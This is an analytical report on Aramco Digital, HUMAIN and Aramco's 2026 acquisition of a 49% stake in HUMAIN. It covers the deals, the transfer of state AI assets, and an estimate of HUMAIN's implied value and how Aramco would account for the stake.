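In May 2026 Ashraf AlTahini replaced Nabil Al-Nuaim as CEO of Aramco Digital. AlTahini, a petroleum engineer by training, had run Aramco's main oil and gas research centre and its digital centre for exploration and production before becoming a senior executive and board member at Aramco Digital. The company said its next phase would concentrate on industrial AI, according to People Matters' *Aramco Digital Appoints Dr. Ashraf AlTahini as CEO succeeding Nabil Al-Nuaim* (2026). Amin had come from outside Aramco, from telecoms, but both of his successors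 were Aramco veterans, which fits Aramco Digital returning to its parent's business.

Aramco Digital also launched its licensed industrial wireless network nationally in early 2026, Fierce Network reported. The network uses the 450 MHz band. Radio signals at such low frequencies travel far, which suits pipelines and remote plants.

At LEAP 2026, held in Riyadh from 31 August to 3 September, Aramco and Aramco Digital announced several agreements and memoranda on cybersecurity, industrial AI and local production of critical technology, according to OGN's *Aramco expands cybersecurity, AI partnerships at LEAP 2026* (2026). Three of the agreements give an idea of the new direction:

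- Aramco Digital and Avathon, an industrial AI company, formed a partnership to build AI for industry under Saudi control, as they announced in *Aramco Digital and Avathon Announce Strategic Partnership to Accelerate Industrial AI* (2026).
- ServiceNow, a US company whose software automates office and IT work, signed a collaboration agreement with Aramco Digital, according to Gulf Daily News' *ServiceNow, Aramco Digital sign AI transformation agreement* (2026).
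- Cyberani, Aramco Digital's cybersecurity business, agreed to provide services to the Saudi technology company Elm. Cyberani (2026) called this a project agreement, so it is probably the firmest of the three.

Also in 2026, Aramco Digital signed a memorandum on industrial AI and digital twins (computer models of real equipment or plants). JPT's *Aramco Inks Deals With SLB, Vallourec, Dassault as It Courts French Investment* suggests that the partner was Dassault, the French software company. None of these four deals involves building a large computing centre like the one in Dammam.

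### Where the two companies still overlap

At the same LEAP, HUMAIN signed an agreement with the national grid company for electricity to an AI data centre in Riyadh, according to OGN's *Saudi Energy signs three agreements to support AI, data centre growth* (2026), and another with the communications ministry, MCIT, to look for partnerships in AI infrastructure. HUMAIN now concentrates on data centres, general-purpose models and foreign customers, while Aramco Digital has the wireless network, the cybersecurity business and access to Aramco's engineers.

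The division was much less clear in May 2025, when HUMAIN launched. That month, Aramco announced agreements with Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Qualcomm that included AI infrastructure, according to IMD. All three companies also became HUMAIN's partners.

HUMAIN and Aramco Digital still overlap mainly in software for businesses. HUMAIN sells HUMAIN One, which uses AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) for work such as payroll and travel booking. Aramco Digital's agreement with ServiceNow could put it in the same market if it sells the software to others rather than mainly using it within the Aramco group. The two companies may also compete for energy and manufacturing customers, since PIF assigned both sectors to HUMAIN at its launch.

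Aramco's 49% stake gives it a reason to decide who serves these customers, but it has not announced a decision. Arab News reported on 3 December 2026 that Aramco had bought the stake to combine resources and improve the use of AI in industry, which is also Aramco Digital's stated purpose. Between the deal and that date, neither Aramco nor HUMAIN appears to have announced a merger, a new chief executive or other change at Aramco Digital. Also on 3 December, Al-Eqtisadiah listed industrial communications and AI among the fields in which Aramco still planned to expand.

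## How state AI assets were brought into HUMAIN

HUMAIN took over other state AI assets in stages over about 18 months, starting with SCAI, a company owned by PIF, and ALLaM, the language model from the government authority SDAIA. Aramco's assets came last, in a deal that closed in November 2026.

### The launch, SCAI and ALLaM

At the launch on 12 May 2025, PIF called HUMAIN a "unified operating company" but named no existing business that would join it. "Unified" seems to have meant that one company would cover everything from data centres to AI models. The word "consolidating" in the launch release refers to Saudi Arabia's position as a leader in AI, not to merging companies. The plan to streamline data-centre projects was the only sign that HUMAIN might take over work from other state bodies. In its annual report for 2025, PIF (2026) counted HUMAIN among the major new companies it had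 launched that year.

SCAI was the easiest business to move, because PIF owned both it and HUMAIN. On 28 October 2025, PIF (2025) announced that it had "recently" transferred SCAI to HUMAIN, without giving an exact date. The move may have begun by the summer, since SCAI's George Nazi was among HUMAIN's first executives and Semafor described SCAI as part of HUMAIN in August.

How ALLaM came to HUMAIN is harder to trace. At the launch, PIF promised that HUMAIN would offer a powerful Arabic language model but did not name it. In August 2025 HUMAIN released the chatbot HUMAIN Chat, which ran on a 34-billion-parameter version of ALLaM. HUMAIN must therefore have had the right to use the model by then, and in October PIF listed ALLaM as one of HUMAIN's own products.

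Staff from SDAIA's National Center for AI also moved to HUMAIN, including Yaser Al-Onaizan, who had led its language-model work. PIF did not say in either release whether SDAIA had given HUMAIN ownership of ALLaM or only a licence. With a licence, SDAIA could keep the model and perhaps offer it to others. SDAIA is a government authority, not a PIF company, so PIF could not have moved ALLaM by itself as it did SCAI.

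### Did HUMAIN absorb Aramco Digital in 2025?

In August 2025 Semafor wrote that HUMAIN "was created by the acquisition and merger of existing AI businesses", including SCAI and Aramco Digital. This was at least roughly right about SCAI but almost certainly wrong about Aramco Digital.

The term sheet that PIF and Aramco signed that October is the best evidence that HUMAIN had not already absorbed Aramco Digital. It was a non-binding outline of a deal that still needed final agreements and any applicable regulatory approvals. PIF announced that it and Aramco "would contribute" AI assets, capabilities and talent to HUMAIN, and that Aramco would acquire a significant minority stake. If HUMAIN had already absorbed Aramco Digital, Aramco would have had much less left to contribute, and it would presumably have received shares or money for the company.

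Aramco still described the deal as a plan the following year. In the *Chairman's message* in Aramco's annual report for 2025, Yasir Al-Rumayyan wrote of a "proposed plan" to unify "certain AI assets" of PIF and Aramco. The word "certain" suggests that Aramco never meant to hand over all its AI work. Aramco Digital also got a new chief executive in May 2026 and kept signing its own deals, which is consistent with that reading, although a company can also keep trading after a change of owner.

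Semafor's mistake is understandable, because by August 2025 HUMAIN had hired Aramco Digital's former chief executive and was presenting the Groq cluster in Dammam as its own. HUMAIN may have taken control of the site's daily business well before any change in ownership. Semafor may also have heard about the planned merger and reported it as complete.

Two days after the term sheet, Bloomberg Law's *Middle East's AI Champions Are Drawing Firepower From Oil Giants* (2025) also treated the deal as complete, reporting that Aramco had "acquired" its stake. Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN* was more careful. It named Aramco Digital and the Groq data centre as relevant assets, but noted that the two sides had given no details of what would move or when. Its list therefore seems to be an informed guess, and is not evidence that Aramco had agreed to give up either one.

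### The closing in November 2026

PIF and Aramco announced on 1 November 2026 that the deal had closed, just over a year after the term sheet. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) described this as formalising the earlier agreement. Aramco now holds 49% of HUMAIN through a wholly owned subsidiary, and PIF has kept 51%. The joint release, which Abdel Azim reproduced, does not name the subsidiary. It could be Aramco Digital, which Aramco wholly owned when it was set up, but large groups often hold such stakes through a separate holding company.

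Aramco is putting about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) of cash into HUMAIN during 2026 and contributing "AI, compute, and digital assets". The assets are a contribution in kind, meaning payment for shares with assets instead of cash. Xinhua's *Saudi Aramco's adjusted net income up 9 pct in Q3* (2026) reports that Aramco gave the same two elements in its third-quarter statement on 3 November. Only two months of the year remained when the deal closed, so Aramco may have paid some of the cash earlier. The companies did not rule out further payments after 2026.

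The $2.6 billion in cash is only about nine days of Aramco's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, which was $28.2 billion in the third quarter. The cash matters much more to HUMAIN. Under Tareq Amin's financing plan, shareholders would have to provide about $10 billion towards 3 gigawatts of data centres, and Aramco's cash would cover roughly a quarter of that if HUMAIN spent it all on building.

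#### What the assets might include

Neither the joint release nor Xinhua's account of the quarterly statement lists the assets. "Compute" could mean the Groq hardware in Dammam, if Aramco owned it, or some of the Nvidia machines that Aramco bought for its own engineers. "Digital" could cover almost any software. The companies said the partnership should help Aramco make money from its existing AI and digital assets, which suggests that the assets are more likely to be products with outside customers than systems built for one gas plant.

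The deal may also have included shares in other AI companies. Yazeed Al-Humied, PIF's deputy governor, said it brought together the two sides' "AI portfolio of investments". He may have meant Aramco's venture stakes, such as those in Rebellions and Together AI, or used "investments" loosely to mean AI projects in general. Al-Eqtisadiah argued that Aramco's investments would be useful to HUMAIN mainly for the market knowledge and contacts with possible partners that Aramco had gained from them.

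#### How Aramco will probably account for the stake

A value for the contributed assets would most likely appear in the notes to Aramco's accounts. With a 49% stake, Aramco would normally use the equity method, recording its share of HUMAIN's profit or loss on a single line and leaving HUMAIN's sales and debts out of its own totals. If HUMAIN lost $1 billion in a year, Aramco would record a loss of $490 million.

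Al-Eqtisadiah's *أرامكو" تكمل الاستحواذ على 49% من "هيوماين" بضخ 9.9 مليار ريال* (2026) reported that PIF and Aramco would both oversee HUMAIN's growth plans. If this means joint control, with major decisions needing both owners' consent, HUMAIN would probably count as a joint venture, and Aramco would generally account for it using the equity method. HUMAIN could then borrow heavily for data centres without adding to Aramco's reported debt, as long as Aramco did not guarantee the loans.

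### What the deal implies about HUMAIN's value

PIF and Aramco did not put a value on HUMAIN in the joint release, but the cash allows a rough minimum. Suppose HUMAIN issued new shares to Aramco and set their price by what Aramco paid in. If PIF held 510 shares, HUMAIN would create 490 more for Aramco, and PIF would sell none. Aramco's payment would then equal 49% of the value of the whole company, including the new money:

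Value of HUMAIN = (cash + value of Aramco's assets) ÷ 0.49

At the official exchange rate of 3.75 riyals to the dollar, the cash is worth $2.64 billion. Dividing that by 0.49 gives a total of about $5.4 billion if Aramco's other assets are worth nothing, and each $1 billion of those assets adds about $2 billion. The asset values in the table are only examples.

| Assumed value of Aramco's assets | Implied value of HUMAIN | PIF's 51% |
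|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5.4 billion | $2.7 billion |
| $1 billion | $7.4 billion | $3.8 billion |
| $3 billion | $11.5 billion | $5.9 billion |
| $5 billion | $15.6 billion | $8.0 billion |

The true figure is probably well above the minimum. In the first row, everything HUMAIN had before Aramco contributed would be worth $2.7 billion, but HUMAIN had invested $3 billion in xAI alone in February 2026. The low figure could be right if HUMAIN had large debts or the xAI stake had lost value. Otherwise, either Aramco's assets were worth a lot or Aramco got its shares cheaply.

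The assumption about new shares is reasonable but not certain. The joint release describes the cash as going "from Aramco to HUMAIN", as it would in a purchase of new shares. But in his *President & CEO's message* for the 2025 annual report, Nasser wrote of a plan to acquire the stake "from PIF", which sounds like a purchase of existing shares. He may have meant that PIF would give up part of its ownership, or the two sides may have changed the structure before closing. When Aramco bought 70% of the chemicals company SABIC from PIF in 2020, the $69.1 billion it paid went to the fund, not to SABIC.

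### Why PIF and Aramco wanted the deal

Aramco's main stated reason for owning part of HUMAIN is that it expects to use HUMAIN's computing to turn advanced AI into applications for its own operations. It had identified about 500 possible uses there by the 2025 annual report. It also expects growing revenue and "attractive margins" as a shareholder. When the two sides signed the term sheet, Nasser added that Aramco was well placed to profit from the energy demand that AI creates. That is a sensible reason for an energy company to take an interest in data centres, though Aramco could sell them energy without owning part of HUMAIN.

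PIF said the deal would help HUMAIN grow and fitted its strategy for 2026 to 2030, which aims to link PIF's companies more closely and give the private sector a larger role. Al-Humied also expected the combined assets to produce more talent and intellectual property. The deal's link to the private sector is weak for now, because the new shareholder is a state-controlled company.

Money was probably a bigger reason than either side's statement suggests. Hancock reported in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (2026) that PIF had largely paid for HUMAIN's growth, and Bloomberg had reported that HUMAIN wanted to raise a $2.5 billion fund for more data centres. Aramco's contribution eases the strain on PIF by bringing in cash from another part of the state. Bloomberg Law saw the same pattern in the United Arab Emirates, where the state oil company ADNOC was also working more closely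 with the country's AI champion.

HUMAIN's ambitions had apparently grown as well. In September 2026 Hancock reported a target of 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, as Semafor had a year earlier, but the joint release in November gave a figure of 3 gigawatts. Aramco's support may have allowed HUMAIN to aim higher, or the figures may cover different kinds of capacity. Either target would be a very large expansion, since all the data centres in Saudi Arabia had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026, according to official data that Hancock cited.

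### One state on both sides

PIF and Aramco did not negotiate as independent companies would. The crown prince chairs both PIF and HUMAIN, and Al-Rumayyan is Aramco's chairman and PIF's governor. The state also owns nearly all of Aramco, directly or through PIF.

The price is therefore weak evidence of what HUMAIN is worth. An independent buyer has a strong reason to resist a high price, but here the state would mostly have been paying itself. The joint release mentions no independent valuation, though Aramco's directors may have commissioned one, since a listed company has duties to all its shareholders.

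Aramco's outside shareholders have the most reason to care about a fair price, though they have little money at stake. If Aramco put in $1 billion more than its HUMAIN shares were worth, it would still own 49% of the excess through HUMAIN, and the other $510 million would in effect pass to PIF. The public owns about 2.5% of Aramco, so its part of the loss would be around $13 million. The precedent is a more serious concern, because the state could ask Aramco to support other PIF companies on similar terms.

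Two outside comments on HUMAIN are relevant to the deal, although both came before it closed. Kurt Davis Jr, who advises on debt and capital at the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, warned in Hancock's article that a stock-market listing in 2029 would come in the middle of construction, with most of the spending still ahead. Aramco's cash helps with this but covers only part of the cost. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that outside investors would help HUMAIN prepare for an arrangement with Washington that secured its access to American chips. Aramco can't do much to help HUMAIN prepare for such an arrangement, since its money also comes from the Saudi state.

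In a broader criticism that Semafor relayed in 2025, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson compared the Saudi plans to China's data-centre boom, in which nearly 80% of computing power went unused. She argued that the kingdom needed the talent and software to develop its own AI applications. Amin generally answers such doubts by saying that HUMAIN sells its capacity in advance. HUMAIN also told Bloomberg in September 2026 that its building programme was on schedule despite the war between the US and Iran. Aramco could help more with Olson's concern than with the others, because it is a large customer that already uses AI in its plants. But if Aramco becomes one of HUMAIN's main customers, its purchases will be little evidence of demand from outside the Saudi state.

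### State AI work outside HUMAIN

Some of the state's AI work remains outside HUMAIN even after the Aramco deal. SDAIA is still the government's authority for data and AI policy. There is a good case for keeping that job out of HUMAIN, since a company that sells AI shouldn't also write the rules for its competitors. But the separation is incomplete, because the crown prince is both prime minister and chairman of HUMAIN.

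The telecoms group stc, which PIF controls, also has its own data centres. It could compete with HUMAIN, but the two are also partners in a data-centre joint venture, which lets HUMAIN add capacity without taking over stc's existing business. PIF could not simply transfer that business to HUMAIN because stc, like Aramco, is a listed company.

Aramco probably also kept a good deal of AI work. Its engineers need systems that run close to wells and gas plants, and Al-Eqtisadiah reports that the company handles about 10 billion data points a day. Aramco could use HUMAIN's computers for some of this work and still keep the data and the finished applications.
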